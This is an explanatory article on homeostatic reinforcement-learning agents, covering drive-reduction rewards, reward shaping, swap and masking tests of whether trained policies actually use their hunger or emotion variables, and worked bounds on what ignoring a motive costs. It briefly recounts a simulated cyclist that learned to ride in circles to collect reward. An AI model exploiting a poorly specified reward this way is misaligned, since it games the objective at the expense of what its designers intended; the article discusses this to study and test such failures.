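# When trained policies ignore the drives and emotions designed to guide them

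## Agents built around an explicit drive or emotion variable

Some artificial agents have a motive variable, a number that represents a drive, need, mood or emotion and that designers include to influence what the agent does. For example, a simulated animal may have a hunger level that rises between meals, or a robot may have a fear signal that rises near a ledge. Designers choose the variable, write the rule for how it changes, and feed it into a neural network. They expect training to teach the network to act on the variable, so that the animal looks for food when its hunger is high.

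Training does not guarantee that the motive variable will influence what the agent does. The network may learn to do well using its other inputs, so that the variable keeps changing without affecting behaviour. This is hard to notice from outside, because the agent can still walk towards food when its hunger variable is high. It is not well known how often this happens in agents with built-in drives. Few researchers have tested for it directly, and much of the evidence comes from related cases, such as agents that follow instructions and animals with ingrained habits.

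### A forager with two needs

A hypothetical agent forages in a simulated field of berry bushes and pools. It has a camera, an energy level and a water level. Both levels drop a little at every time step. Eating raises energy, drinking raises water, and the designers want both levels to stay at 100. This target is the set point, the value at which the agent should hold an internal quantity.

The forager's policy is a trained network that takes in the camera image and the two levels and outputs a probability for each possible action, such as walking left, eating or drinking. After every action the forager receives a reward, which is a single number. Training aims to maximize the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

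Gradient training adjusts the network in small steps to increase the forager's total reward. The forager acts for a while, and an algorithm estimates, for each weight in the network, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought in more reward. It shifts all the weights a little in the better direction and repeats. The algorithm doesn't take the designers' intentions into account, so a connection from the energy level to the actions tends to strengthen only where that increases reward.

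In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward itself comes from the internal levels. Designers first define the drive, D, which measures how far the internal state is from its set points. If h is the pair of levels, energy e and water w, a common choice is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(100-e)^2 + (100-w)^2}$$

The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

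$$r = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

Suppose a meal or a drink adds 24 units, and ignore the small loss at each step.

| Energy | Water | Action | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | eat | 50.0 | 34.0 | +16.0 |
| 60 | 70 | drink | 50.0 | 40.4 | +9.6 |
| 60 | 40 | eat | 72.1 | 62.1 | +10.0 |
| 60 | 40 | drink | 72.1 | 53.8 | +18.3 |
| 100 | 70 | eat | 30.0 | 38.4 | −8.4 |

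The forager does better to eat when its water is at 70 and to drink when its water is at 40, even though the camera could show the same bush and pool in every row. Eating on a full stomach lowers its reward, because energy overshoots the set point. Since the best action depends on energy and water levels that the camera does not show, designers also feed those levels into the policy. Feeding in a signal so that actions can depend on it is called conditioning.

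*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a working agent of this type. Its network combines the agent's energy level with observations of the outside world, passes both through a hidden layer and then a recurrent layer that provides memory, and outputs action probabilities. In one of the test worlds, a row of five cells with food at one end, energy falls by 0.003 per step and a meal adds 0.1, so one meal offsets the loss from about 33 steps. The drive is the squared distance between energy and its set point of 0, and the reward is 100 times the decrease in drive. An episode ends if energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

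In this agent, as in the forager, energy is an input to both the reward calculation and the policy. The reward calculation works even if the policy ignores its energy input.

### Where the idea comes from

The ideas behind these agents are older than machine learning. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, described an organism as a system with a few "essential variables", such as body temperature and blood glucose, that must stay within bounds for it to survive. In psychology, Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory of 1943 defined a need as a departure from the body's optimum and a drive as what links the need to behaviour that removes it. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, trace the modern mathematics of such agents back to Hull. They also point out that this mathematics filled a gap, because standard reinforcement learning explains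 how an agent learns to collect rewards but leaves the designer to decide what counts as a reward.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, supplied the definition of reward as drive reduction, and proved that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body stable. In discrete time steps the argument takes one line. Let γ be the discount factor, the number below 1 by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward. Then

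$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,[D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1})] \;=\; D(h_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t D(h_{t+1})$$

The starting drive D(h₀) is fixed, so maximizing the left side means minimizing the discounted sum of future drives. Discounting is essential because when γ equals 1, rises and falls in drive cancel, so only the starting and final drives matter and the agent loses nothing by going hungry in between.

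The theorem describes what happens to the internal state but doesn't specify how the policy brings that about, and in Keramati and Gutkin's own example, behaviour starts before there is any deficit to sense. Rats given ethanol lose body heat. When a distinctive cue came before each daily injection, the drop in temperature faded over eight days, and when the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol on the ninth day, temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent also learned to start warming itself at the cue, while its temperature was still at the set point. An agent can therefore serve its drive well through actions that an outside signal triggers before the drive changes, which already makes the link between variable and behaviour looser than the word "drive" suggests.

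The fullest recent case for building such agents is the framework of "interoceptive AI", named after interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) set it out in a preprint, *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in August 2026. The framework gives an agent internal states whose dynamics are separate from the environment's, though the environment can influence them. The agent keeps these states relatively stable by regulating them, and they are its primary source of reward. Lee and colleagues call them a "universal and valuable context", universal because an energy level means the same in a desert as in a forest, and valuable because reward depends on them.

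Lee and colleagues expect practical gains from this. An agent could explore when its needs are met and return to known food sources when they are not, whereas current methods often reward novelty for its own sake. A stable internal context might also help a network learn new things without overwriting old ones, by selecting different parts of the network for different conditions. They base these expectations more on biology than on results, and they leave implementing the exploration mechanism in deep networks to future work. The same group has built a test bed, *EVAAA*, in which agents must keep satiation, hydration, temperature and bodily damage within bounds. In *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a language-model agent, giving it explicit desires and having it choose its own tasks to satisfy them.

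In the press release for the 2026 paper, AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, first author Sungwoo Lee describes internal state as "not simply as a signal to monitor, but as a context for judgment". The designers hope the policy will treat it this way. Feeding the signal into the policy makes it available as context, but whether the policy uses it depends on what the network learns.

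### Reliance and bypass

In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, defines "knowing" and "caring" operationally. A system "knows" a fact if the fact is represented somewhere inside it, and "cares" about the fact if the fact changes what the system does. A forager might therefore "know" its energy level without "caring" about it.

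The measurable version of caring is reliance: how much the policy's actions change when the motive variable alone is changed. One way to write it is

$$\text{reliance}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,d\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,m),\;\pi(\cdot\mid x,m')\big)\big]$$

where π is the policy, m is the true value of the motive variable, m′ is some other plausible value, x is everything else the policy receives, and d is the gap between the two sets of action probabilities, averaged over many situations. Put the forager between a bush and a pool. If it heads for the bush with probability 0.9 when the energy input is 20, and with probability 0.2 when the input is 95, the gap is 0.7 and reliance in that situation is high. If it heads for the bush with probability 0.85 whatever the energy input, reliance there is zero.

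Bypass means low reliance on the motive variable in a policy that was designed to depend on it. In the extreme case, the policy's actions do not depend on the variable at all, and the policy is motive-blind. Broekens, in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, discusses agents in which an emotion is a by-product of learning. For instance, the value the agent expects from its current situation can be labelled hope when it is positive and fear when it is negative. If nobody intended such a label to steer the agent, a policy that ignores it does not meet the definition of bypass.

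Good performance does not rule out bypass. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) measure a predictive model's reliance on a variable, which they call "model reliance", by switching that variable's values between cases. This makes the variable uninformative but preserves its usual spread. They then divide the model's error after the switch by its error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means the switch doubles the error. Models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different ratios. Their measure is based on lost accuracy, whereas reliance in an agent is judged by changed actions, and a forager may change its route without losing any reward. Still, two foragers with equal scores may likewise depend on their energy inputs to quite different degrees.

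A finding of low reliance still leaves open how the policy got there, and people easily run together three different histories.

The policy may never have learned to use the variable. Perhaps food was so plentiful in training that eating at every bush worked well enough, so training never strengthened the connection from the energy level to the actions.

Alternatively, the policy may have used the variable for a time and then stopped. Early in training, the forager might eat only when its energy is low, then later settle into a fixed circuit of bushes and pools that keeps both levels near 100 without using either to decide what to do. Testing copies saved during training can distinguish this from a policy that never learned to use the variable, but testing only the finished agent cannot.

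The last possibility is that the policy responds to need through a learned proxy, a quantity the network computes internally and uses in place of the motive variable. In Yoshida and Man's row of cells, energy falls by a fixed amount per step and rises by a fixed amount per meal, so a network with memory could in principle track its energy by counting steps and meals, without using the energy reading. Such an agent would go for food at the right times, but changing the reading would not affect its behaviour. This is the hardest of the three possibilities to detect, because the agent really is acting on something like hunger.

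### Three tests and the questions they answer

In a retraining test, researchers train a second agent without the signal and compare its performance with the first agent's. The comparison shows whether the signal is useful for learning the task. It does not show whether the original policy uses the signal, because the second agent is a different network that may have found a different solution.

Yoshida and Man's food-sharing experiment includes such a comparison, though the signal is a partner's energy rather than the agent's own. One agent could either eat food or pass it to a partner that had no other supply, and part of the agent's drive came from the partner's need. Only some of these agents received a reading of the partner's energy, but both kinds kept themselves and their partners going through long episodes. Agents without the reading passed food often, giving the partner more than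 it needed, while agents with the reading passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low. Judged by episode length alone, the reading would have seemed almost useless, but the policies that had it appear to have used it. The opposite error is also possible, because a retraining test would still show a gap if a signal helped an agent find good behaviour early in training but played no part in the finished policy.

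A masking test removes the signal from an agent that is already trained, to see whether its policy still performs without it. But a network built to take an energy input must still receive some value in its place. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, catalogue 26 methods that explain a model by removing inputs. Some substitute zeros, some a default value, and some an average over many values. Substituting a zero would signal to the forager that it is about to starve, but to Yoshida and Man's agent in its row of cells, it would signal that the agent is at its set point and needs nothing.

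The swap test replaces the signal with another plausible value instead of blanking it, keeps all other inputs fixed, and records whether the actions change. For example, the tester freezes the camera image in front of the bush and the pool, sets the energy input to 20, then to 95, and compares the action probabilities. Of the three tests, this one comes closest to the definition of reliance, and it checks for bypass by measuring whether the trained policy acts on the variable. One of its limits is that a result near zero is consistent with all three of the histories above.

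These tests matter most to people who want to infer an agent's motives from its variables. This is appealing because most of a trained network is hard to interpret, whereas an energy level is a labelled number with a known meaning. Zador's essay in The Transmitter presents hunger as a model for AI safety because a small set of wants durably controls a much larger cognitive system. Vekić, Salah and Akdag (2026), in *Emotional Plants*, argue that agents should monitor and report their own affective states, partly for the sake of the people who deal with them. Broekens expects a robot whose fear is grounded in its learning to be easier for people to understand, and adds that an emotion signal would help with this "even if the emotion is purely an epiphenomenon", meaning a by-product with no effect on behaviour.

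An auditor needs more than a log of energy and behavior to tell whether a forager ate because its energy was low. A motive-blind forager, which eats at every bush it passes regardless of its energy, also loses energy between bushes and recovers it at each one. Its log can therefore show the same energy reading of 20, followed by the same walk to the bush and the same meal, as the log of a forager that responds to low energy.

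## How a motive can reach behaviour, and which paths training can close

A forager's hunger can affect its actions only through a connection that its designers build. They can let hunger change the reward, feed it to the policy as an input, or use it to adjust learning settings such as the learning rate. They can also let it control how random the agent's choices are, shift weight between separate modules, or trigger a fixed rule that overrides the policy. Of these six paths, training can cut those inside the network but can only reduce the influence of those outside it.

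In *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) reviewed 52 papers and classified them by what the emotion variable does. It can modify the reward, modify the state used for decisions, tune the learning process, or influence action selection, either through randomness or by switching between modules. In the last category, epiphenomenon, the variable affects neither learning nor behaviour. One agent in this category derives wellness and fatigue from simulated blood sugar, pain and energy, but its controller doesn't use them. Moerland and colleagues recommend this design when the aim is only to show people what state an agent is in. The survey has no separate category for a fixed override.

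The classification records what designers connected, which may differ from what the trained agent uses. If a policy learns to ignore a fear signal, the signal has no effect on behaviour even though the wiring is unchanged. Many of the surveyed papers on learning performance compare the emotional agent with a baseline trained without emotion. This comparison tests whether including the emotion in training changes performance, but not whether the finished policy depends on it.

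### The reward

Many of the surveyed agents receive an ordinary task reward plus a drive reward, which is usually the fall in drive from one step to the next. Suppose the forager's drive goes from 50 to 34, then up to 40, then down to 30. The drive rewards are 16, −6 and 10. They add up to 20, the starting drive minus the final one, because the middle values cancel. This is called a telescoping sum.

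Discounting makes the cancellation incomplete. The drive at each later step still counts for 1−γ of its size, or 1% when the discount factor γ is 0.99. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) derives the continuous-time version, in which the factor is the logarithm of γ, also about 1% in size at that γ.

This small remainder decides whether a drive reward can change what an agent with a task should do. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards are harmless, in the sense that they leave the best policy for the original task unchanged. Their recipe assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent

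$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from s to s′. If the potential is minus the drive, the payment is D(h) − γD(h′). Its discounted sum over an endless run is D(h₀), the starting drive, whatever the agent does, as long as the drive stays within bounds. No policy can earn more of it than any other. Plain drive reduction differs from this payment by one term:

$$D(h) - D(h') = \big[D(h) - \gamma D(h')\big] - (1-\gamma)\,D(h')$$

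The bracketed expression doesn't change which policy is best. Only the last term, a small penalty on any remaining drive, gives the agent an incentive to meet its needs.

Giving the forager a job shows how weak that reason can be. It earns 1 point per step for patrolling the field, or 0.4 points per step if it also takes time to tend its needs. Its drive starts at 50 and stays there if it only patrols, while tending brings the drive to 0 in one step and keeps it there. For simplicity, the forager cannot starve. The table gives the discounted totals.

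| Reward | Discount factor | Patrol only | Tend needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 0.99 | 100 | 40 |
| Task plus D(h) − γD(h′) | 0.99 | 150 | 90 |
| Task plus D(h) − D(h′) | 0.99 | 100 | 90 |
| Task alone | 0.9 | 10 | 4 |
| Task plus D(h) − γD(h′) | 0.9 | 60 | 54 |
| Task plus D(h) − D(h′) | 0.9 | 10 | 54 |

The version with the discount factor adds 50 to both columns, so patrolling stays ahead by the same margin. Plain drive reduction makes tending the better choice at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.99. At 0.99, the designers would have to multiply the drive reward by more than 1.2 to make tending the better choice. No multiplier would work for the version with the discount factor. Moerland and colleagues write the added drive reward without the discount factor, and note that reinforcement-learning researchers call such additions reward shaping. The theorem does not strictly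 cover their formula, so the drive can still have some influence.

The theorem leaves the best policy for the task unchanged, but that policy doesn't always ignore hunger. If the forager could starve and lose its patrol income, it would have to eat to do its job well. If an episode stops after T steps, the total becomes D(h₀) − γᵀD(h_T), so the forager can also gain by eating just before the end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual remedy, which is to set the potential to zero in every final state.

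A harmless drive reward can still influence an agent early in training. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no such rewards but starts with different value estimates. For the forager, this is like starting with the belief that low-drive states are good, so it may seek food at first and stop once experience has corrected the belief. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence holds for learners that store values in a table and does not automatically extend to neural networks.

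Designers who want hunger to compete with the task need a reward term that does not cancel. In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) sets the reward to the task reward minus λ times a penalty for the current deviation. If the penalty is the drive itself, plain drive reduction has nearly the same effect as this formula with λ set to 1−γ, which is why it is weak at high discount factors. Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting the penalty may prevent task success from compensating for severe internal instability. But if λ is fixed, a large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty. A poorly chosen term can also produce unwanted behaviour. In slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned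 to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

When the drive is the only reward, the factor 1−γ scales the whole objective, which does not change which policy is best. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that maximising reward also keeps the body stable applies to this setting. The simulated four-legged animal in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this setting in practice. It searches for two kinds of food, and its reward is 100 times the fall in drive, minus small costs for bad posture and motor effort. Changing the weights on the two nutrients changed the animal's long-term feeding pattern.

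Those results show that the reward affected behaviour through training, but not whether the finished policy uses the nutrient readings that make up 2 of its 69 inputs. A reward changes the weights only during training. Once the weights are fixed, the drive can influence an action only through some other path.

### An input to the policy

The survey's "state modification" category covers agents whose motive variable is part of the information they act on. The social robot Maggie's state includes its strongest drive. When the robot becomes afraid, fear takes that drive's place, and the robot learns separate action values for that condition. A table of values has separate entries for fear and calm, but learning can still give both the same preferred action. In a neural network, the energy reading passes through adjustable weights, and if these shrink to zero, the policy becomes motive-blind.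 This can happen during training when other inputs are enough to earn the reward, and how easily it happens depends partly on how designers connect the reading to the network.

Yoshida and Man's experiments show what happens when a drive-based agent can see a partner's need but has no reason to act on it. They are not evidence about how the agent responds to its own hunger. In the food-sharing task, their simplest world, each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy turns low with probability 0.1 per step and stays low until the agent gets food. The agent that holds the food, called the possessor, has a drive of about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low.

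For a well-fed possessor, passing food carries a 10% risk that its own energy will drop, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. If its reward depends only on its own energy, it gets nothing in return, even if it can see the partner's energy. Yoshida and Man also trained possessors whose drive included half of the partner's drive. Feeding a partner with low energy cuts these possessors' drive by about 1.47, well above the expected increase of 0.29.

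Twenty agents were trained in each of four conditions: neither feature, seeing the partner's energy, coupling to the partner's drive, and both. Agents that could only see the partner's energy rarely kept the partner alive for long and did about as well as agents with neither feature. Only agents with coupling learned to share food. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports the same pattern in the simple world, a row of cells and an open field.

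In a harder version, the possessor had to infer the partner's energy from an "expression" made of five numbers. It trained a small decoder network on its own expressions and energy levels, then applied the decoder to the partner. In the row of cells, pairs in which the possessor only observed the partner lasted about 350 steps on average. Pairs with coupling lasted about 2,150, and pairs with both lasted between 2,600 and 2,800. When Yoshida and Man left the decoder untrained, which distorted its readings, coupled pairs still lasted about 1,600 steps, though with wide variation between runs. They had not expected this and did not establish why.

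The comparison separates the input path from the reward path more cleanly than most work on such agents. A visible need had little effect on behaviour until the reward made it worth acting on. The evidence is how often agents passed food and how long pairs survived. Without a swap test, it does not measure reliance directly.

### Settings of the learning algorithm

Emotion can also adjust the learning algorithm. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that chemical messengers in the brain act as a reinforcement learner's settings, with acetylcholine as the learning rate and serotonin as the discount factor. Moerland and colleagues describe an agent, built by von Haugwitz and others in 2012, whose learning rate is 1 minus surprise and whose discount factor is 1 minus fear. If the patrolling forager with plain drive reduction set its discount factor this way, a steady fear of 0.01 would make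 patrolling the better choice, and a steady fear of 0.1 would make it tending. Fear would then change which behaviour training favours without being an input to the policy.

Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, proposes a system of this type with three signals. Stress sets the learning rate:

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\text{base}}\,\big(1+\lambda\tanh(\sigma)\big)$$

Here σ is the stress level, a running average of how far outcomes fall short of the agent's predictions. Because tanh never exceeds 1, stress can raise the learning rate to at most 1+λ times its base value. Curiosity sets the size of a training bonus for random behaviour, and confidence limits how far a single update can move the policy. Tiwari presents faster learning and better adaptation as a hypothesis.

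Weight updates cannot rewrite these formulas, which lie outside the network, but they can change the formulas' inputs. Stress responds to unexpected failure, so it fades if an agent that keeps failing learns to predict failure accurately. The extra learning that stress was meant to trigger then fades too, even though the agent still performs poorly.

The path also closes when training stops. Once the weights are frozen, a higher learning rate has no effect, so a logged spike in stress cannot alter the next action. Past stress may still have changed the weights, so two agents with different histories can behave differently even though current stress affects neither.

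### The randomness of action choice

Many policies compute a score for each action and then turn the scores into probabilities. With two actions, the probability of the higher-scoring one is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\tau}}$$

where g is the gap between the scores and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes choices more random as it rises. Candia-Rivera lets an internal variable set the temperature, and describes two opposite uses. Under a cautious rule, a worsening internal state lowers the temperature and the agent sticks to what it knows. Under a searching rule, it raises the temperature and the agent tries more alternatives.

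Suppose hunger raises the forager's temperature from 1 to 2. With a score gap of 2, the probability of its preferred action drops from 0.88 to 0.73. With a gap of 20, the probability is above 0.99 at both temperatures. A network can therefore neutralise the temperature change by enlarging its scores. Training favours this when one action is clearly better, because every random departure from that action reduces reward. If the network also receives the hunger reading, it can compensate more precisely by doubling its scores whenever the temperature doubles.

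The temperature keeps its influence better in some agents than in others. In an agent that learns action values, the scores are predictions of future reward, so scores ten times too large would be wrong and later updates would shrink them. A policy network trained directly on reward has no such constraint, but a bonus for random behaviour, like the one Tiwari ties to curiosity, limits how far its scores can grow. The temperature also keeps its influence wherever two actions are about equally good, because training does little to widen the gap between their scores.

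Even an intact temperature path does little of what people usually expect from a motive, because it changes how consistently the agent follows its preferences but never their order. Hunger acting through this path cannot turn a preference for water into a preference for food. Broekens makes a similar point about fear. In animals, fear immediately makes them flee or freeze, and freezing gives them time to take in more information. Fear that only adjusts how random an agent's choices are might improve its average performance over its lifetime, but it does not reproduce that immediate response.

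### The weighting of separate modules

A controller can contain several modules, each with its own action scores, and the motive can set the weight each module gets. Two of the agents that Moerland and colleagues review switch between behaviours when frustration is high. In another, happiness increases the weight of a value function that favours places the agent has not visited recently.

Suppose the forager has a food module that favours eating by 2 points and a water module that favours drinking by 2 points. When it is hungry, the weights are 0.9 for food and 0.1 for water, so eating leads by 1.6. When it is thirsty, the weights are reversed and drinking leads by 1.6. At a temperature of 1, the probability of eating is 0.83 when the forager is hungry and 0.17 when it is thirsty.

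Now suppose training enlarges the food module's preference to 40 points. Eating leads by 35.8 when the forager is hungry and by 2.2 when it is thirsty, so it will usually eat either way. The weights still shift as designed, but the shift rarely changes the action. Training can also make the modules alike. If both learn the same route around the field, changing their weights does not change the forager's route.

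This is most likely when all the modules learn from the same total reward, because nothing then ties the food module to food. If each module learns values from its own reward, its scores have a fixed meaning and are harder to inflate. The modules can still become alike where a single behaviour satisfies both needs, as when a bush grows beside a pool.

### A fixed override

An override is a rule outside the network that takes control under set conditions. The designers might program the forager to walk to the nearest bush and eat whenever its energy falls below 20. Weight updates cannot weaken this rule. The simulated body in Yoshida and Man's open field has a related constraint. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move, whatever actions its network selects, and depends on its partner to bring it food.

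Training can still change how often an override applies. The forager might learn a circuit that keeps its energy above 20, so that the rule never applies. This may be what the designers want, but the network can achieve it without using the energy reading. Or the forager might leave eating entirely to the rule. If training always includes the override, the forager gets food without learning when to eat, and the network can specialise in patrolling.

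In a forager of the latter kind, a swap test on the network alone shows no reliance on energy, but the same test on the whole agent shows strong reliance near the threshold, because lowering the reading from 25 to 15 sends the forager to a bush. If someone later removes the rule, perhaps because the forager has never gone hungry, it may starve.

Designers can also combine paths. In von Haugwitz's agent, changes in happiness supply the reward, surprise and fear adjust learning, and anger sets the temperature. A tester has to change the paths in such an agent one at a time to find out which still work.

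| Path | Ways an agent can bypass the motive | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The task reward outweighs the drive reward, or the drive reward cancels | Retraining without the drive reward produces the same behaviour |
| Input to the policy | The connection weakens, or a learned proxy replaces the reading | A swap test changes the reading but not the actions |
| Learning settings | The signal fades as predictions improve, or training stops | Retraining with the setting held constant gives the same policy; changing the signal in a frozen agent has no effect |
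| Randomness | The network enlarges its scores or adjusts them to the temperature | Action probabilities barely change across temperatures, and score gaps grow during training |
| Module weighting | One module dominates, or the modules become alike | Changing the weights by hand leaves the actions the same; running each module alone shows which cause applies |
| Fixed override | The agent avoids the trigger, or leaves the need to the rule | Logs show how often the rule applies; disabling it shows whether the policy can meet the need alone |

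## Why training can favour a policy that ignores the motive

If the forager's other inputs already show whether it is hungry, a policy that ignores the motive loses very little reward. Training can therefore produce such a policy, but it does not have to, because many policies can earn nearly the same reward and the learning process determines which one the agent ends up with.

Most of the published theory is about robots that follow instructions or networks that classify images. Applying it to the forager gives worked examples, not published findings about drive-based agents.

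### How much information the motive can add

In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) calculated what a policy loses by ignoring an input. Their robots receive a camera image and a written instruction, and learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Each demonstration supplies many camera frames but only one instruction, and demonstrations with different instructions rarely contain similar frames, so the image alone is usually enough to identify the instruction.

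The calculation still works if a motive m replaces the instruction. Let o be everything else the policy receives and a the action it should imitate. The entropy H(m|o) is the uncertainty about m, in bits, that remains once o is known. The conditional mutual information I(a;m|o) is the amount by which learning m reduces the remaining uncertainty about the action. It has two equivalent forms:

$$I(a;m\mid o)=H(a\mid o)-H(a\mid o,m)=H(m\mid o)-H(m\mid o,a)$$

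Entropy cannot be negative when m takes separate values, so dropping the last term gives a ceiling:

$$I(a;m\mid o)\le H(m\mid o)$$

A continuous energy level has to be rounded into bands before this step is valid.

In imitation learning, the training loss measures how improbable the policy makes the demonstrated actions. The lowest loss a policy can reach is the uncertainty about the action that its inputs leave. If L(o,m) is that minimum with the motive and L(o) the minimum without it, then

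$$L(o,m)\le L(o)\le L(o,m)+H(m\mid o)$$

Suppose the forager copies an expert that is hungry half the time and thirsty the other half. If the surroundings carry no information about the expert's motive, H(m|o) is 1 bit. If they allow a correct guess 95% of the time in every situation, H(m|o) drops to 0.29 bits, and at 99% it drops to 0.08 bits. In the 99% case, ignoring the motive can raise the loss by at most 0.08 bits per action.

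The ceiling can be far above the actual loss from ignoring the motive, because a motive that is impossible to guess may still make no difference to the action. The ceiling can also be higher than it looks. Xu and colleagues give the example of a visible drawer, which suggests an instruction to open or close it. If both instructions are equally likely and the image does not show which applies, one bit of uncertainty remains.

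The bound limits the penalty for ignoring the motive, but it does not show that training leads to a policy that ignores it. A later paper from the same group, *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), repeats the derivation and adds that gradient descent is biased towards the image-only policy because that policy is simpler. *APT* does not prove this added claim, but it may well be right, and robot experiments do find policies that neglect their instructions.

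### What ignoring the motive costs in reward

The forager learns from reward and has no expert to copy, so it needs a different bound. Consider a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1. Take the best policy that sees both o and m, and build a motive-blind policy from it as follows. Guess m from o, then do whatever the best policy would do if the guess were right. When the guess is right, the two policies earn the same. When it is wrong, the blind policy loses at most 1. Hence

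$$V^*-V_{\text{blind}}\le P(\text{the guess of } m \text{ is wrong})$$

where V* is the average reward of the best policy and V_blind that of the blind one. This is a short derivation for the forager, not a result from the robotics papers.

The exact loss of the best possible blind policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\mathbb{E}_{m\mid o}\max_a r(o,m,a)-\max_a\mathbb{E}_{m\mid o}\,r(o,m,a)\Big]$$

The first term allows a different action for each motive, and the second requires the same action for all of them. Suppose the forager is between a bush and a pool, and the right choice earns 1 and the wrong choice 0. With no other hint about its need, ignoring the motive lowers the expected reward by 0.5. If the location predicts its need 95% of the time, the loss is 0.05, and if the wrong choice also earns 0.7 instead of 0, the loss is 0.015. Where a bush grows beside a pool and one trip serves both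 needs, there is no loss even if the motive is completely unpredictable.

Over many steps, a low error rate no longer guarantees a small loss. Suppose o and m together describe the situation fully, and the blind policy guesses wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations it meets. With discount factor γ, the discounted number of wrong actions is ε/(1−γ). Each could cost everything the agent might still earn, which is at most 1/(1−γ). The total loss is therefore at most

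$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For γ = 0.99 and a 1% error rate, the bound on the loss is 100, the largest total the agent could ever earn, so the bound is uninformative. How close the loss comes to 100 depends on whether mistakes are reversible. If the forager earns 1 per step and a wrong guess loses it only that step's reward, a 1% error rate lowers its total from 100 to 99. If a wrong guess kills it, the total falls to about 50.

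The error rate also depends on the policy. A forager that misses a meal may wander off its usual route into places where its surroundings are a poor guide to its needs. Its guesses get worse there, after mistakes have already begun to accumulate, so an error rate measured on a well-fed agent's route can be too low.

### A linear model of two competing inputs

A model small enough to solve by hand shows which policy gradient training picks when two inputs carry the same information. Let m be +1 when the forager is hungry and −1 when it is thirsty, and let the correct output also be m. A cue c, perhaps from the visual part of the network, equals 3m. The output is

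$$\hat y = w\,m+v\,c$$

and the forager walks to the bush if the output is positive and to the pool if it is negative. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent reduces the squared error.

Each update changes the weights in proportion to their inputs, so v grows three times as fast as w. The cue's input is also three times larger, so the cue contributes nine times as much to the output as the motive does. Training stops when w + 3v = 1, at w = 0.1 and v = 0.3, with the motive supplying a tenth of the output and the cue the rest.

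A swap test on this network flips m and keeps the cue fixed. For a hungry forager, the output drops from 1 to 0.8, which is still positive, so the action does not change. Flipping only the cue gives −0.8 and sends the forager to the pool. The motive therefore affects the network's output but not its choices. In general, if the cue is k times as large as the motive, the motive's share of the output is 1/(1+k²), which is a half at k = 1 and about 1% at k = 10. An arbitrary choice of units can therefore determine which input controls the action.

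Now suppose the cue has the wrong sign in 5% of cases, while the motive reading is always right. The only solution without errors gives the motive full weight. The table shows how much each input contributes to the output when the cue and motive agree, with a learning rate of 0.01 and updates averaged over all cases.

| Updates | Perfect cue: motive | Perfect cue: cue | 95% cue: motive | 95% cue: cue |
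|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The policy still relies mainly on the imperfect cue early in training because most examples reward following it. Correcting the remaining errors is about 56 times slower than the initial learning. After roughly 320 updates, the motive influences the action more than the cue does, and from then on flipping the motive alone changes the action. The simple model therefore predicts that reliance on the motive grows with training, which implies that a designer who finds a policy that ignores the motive should keep training it.

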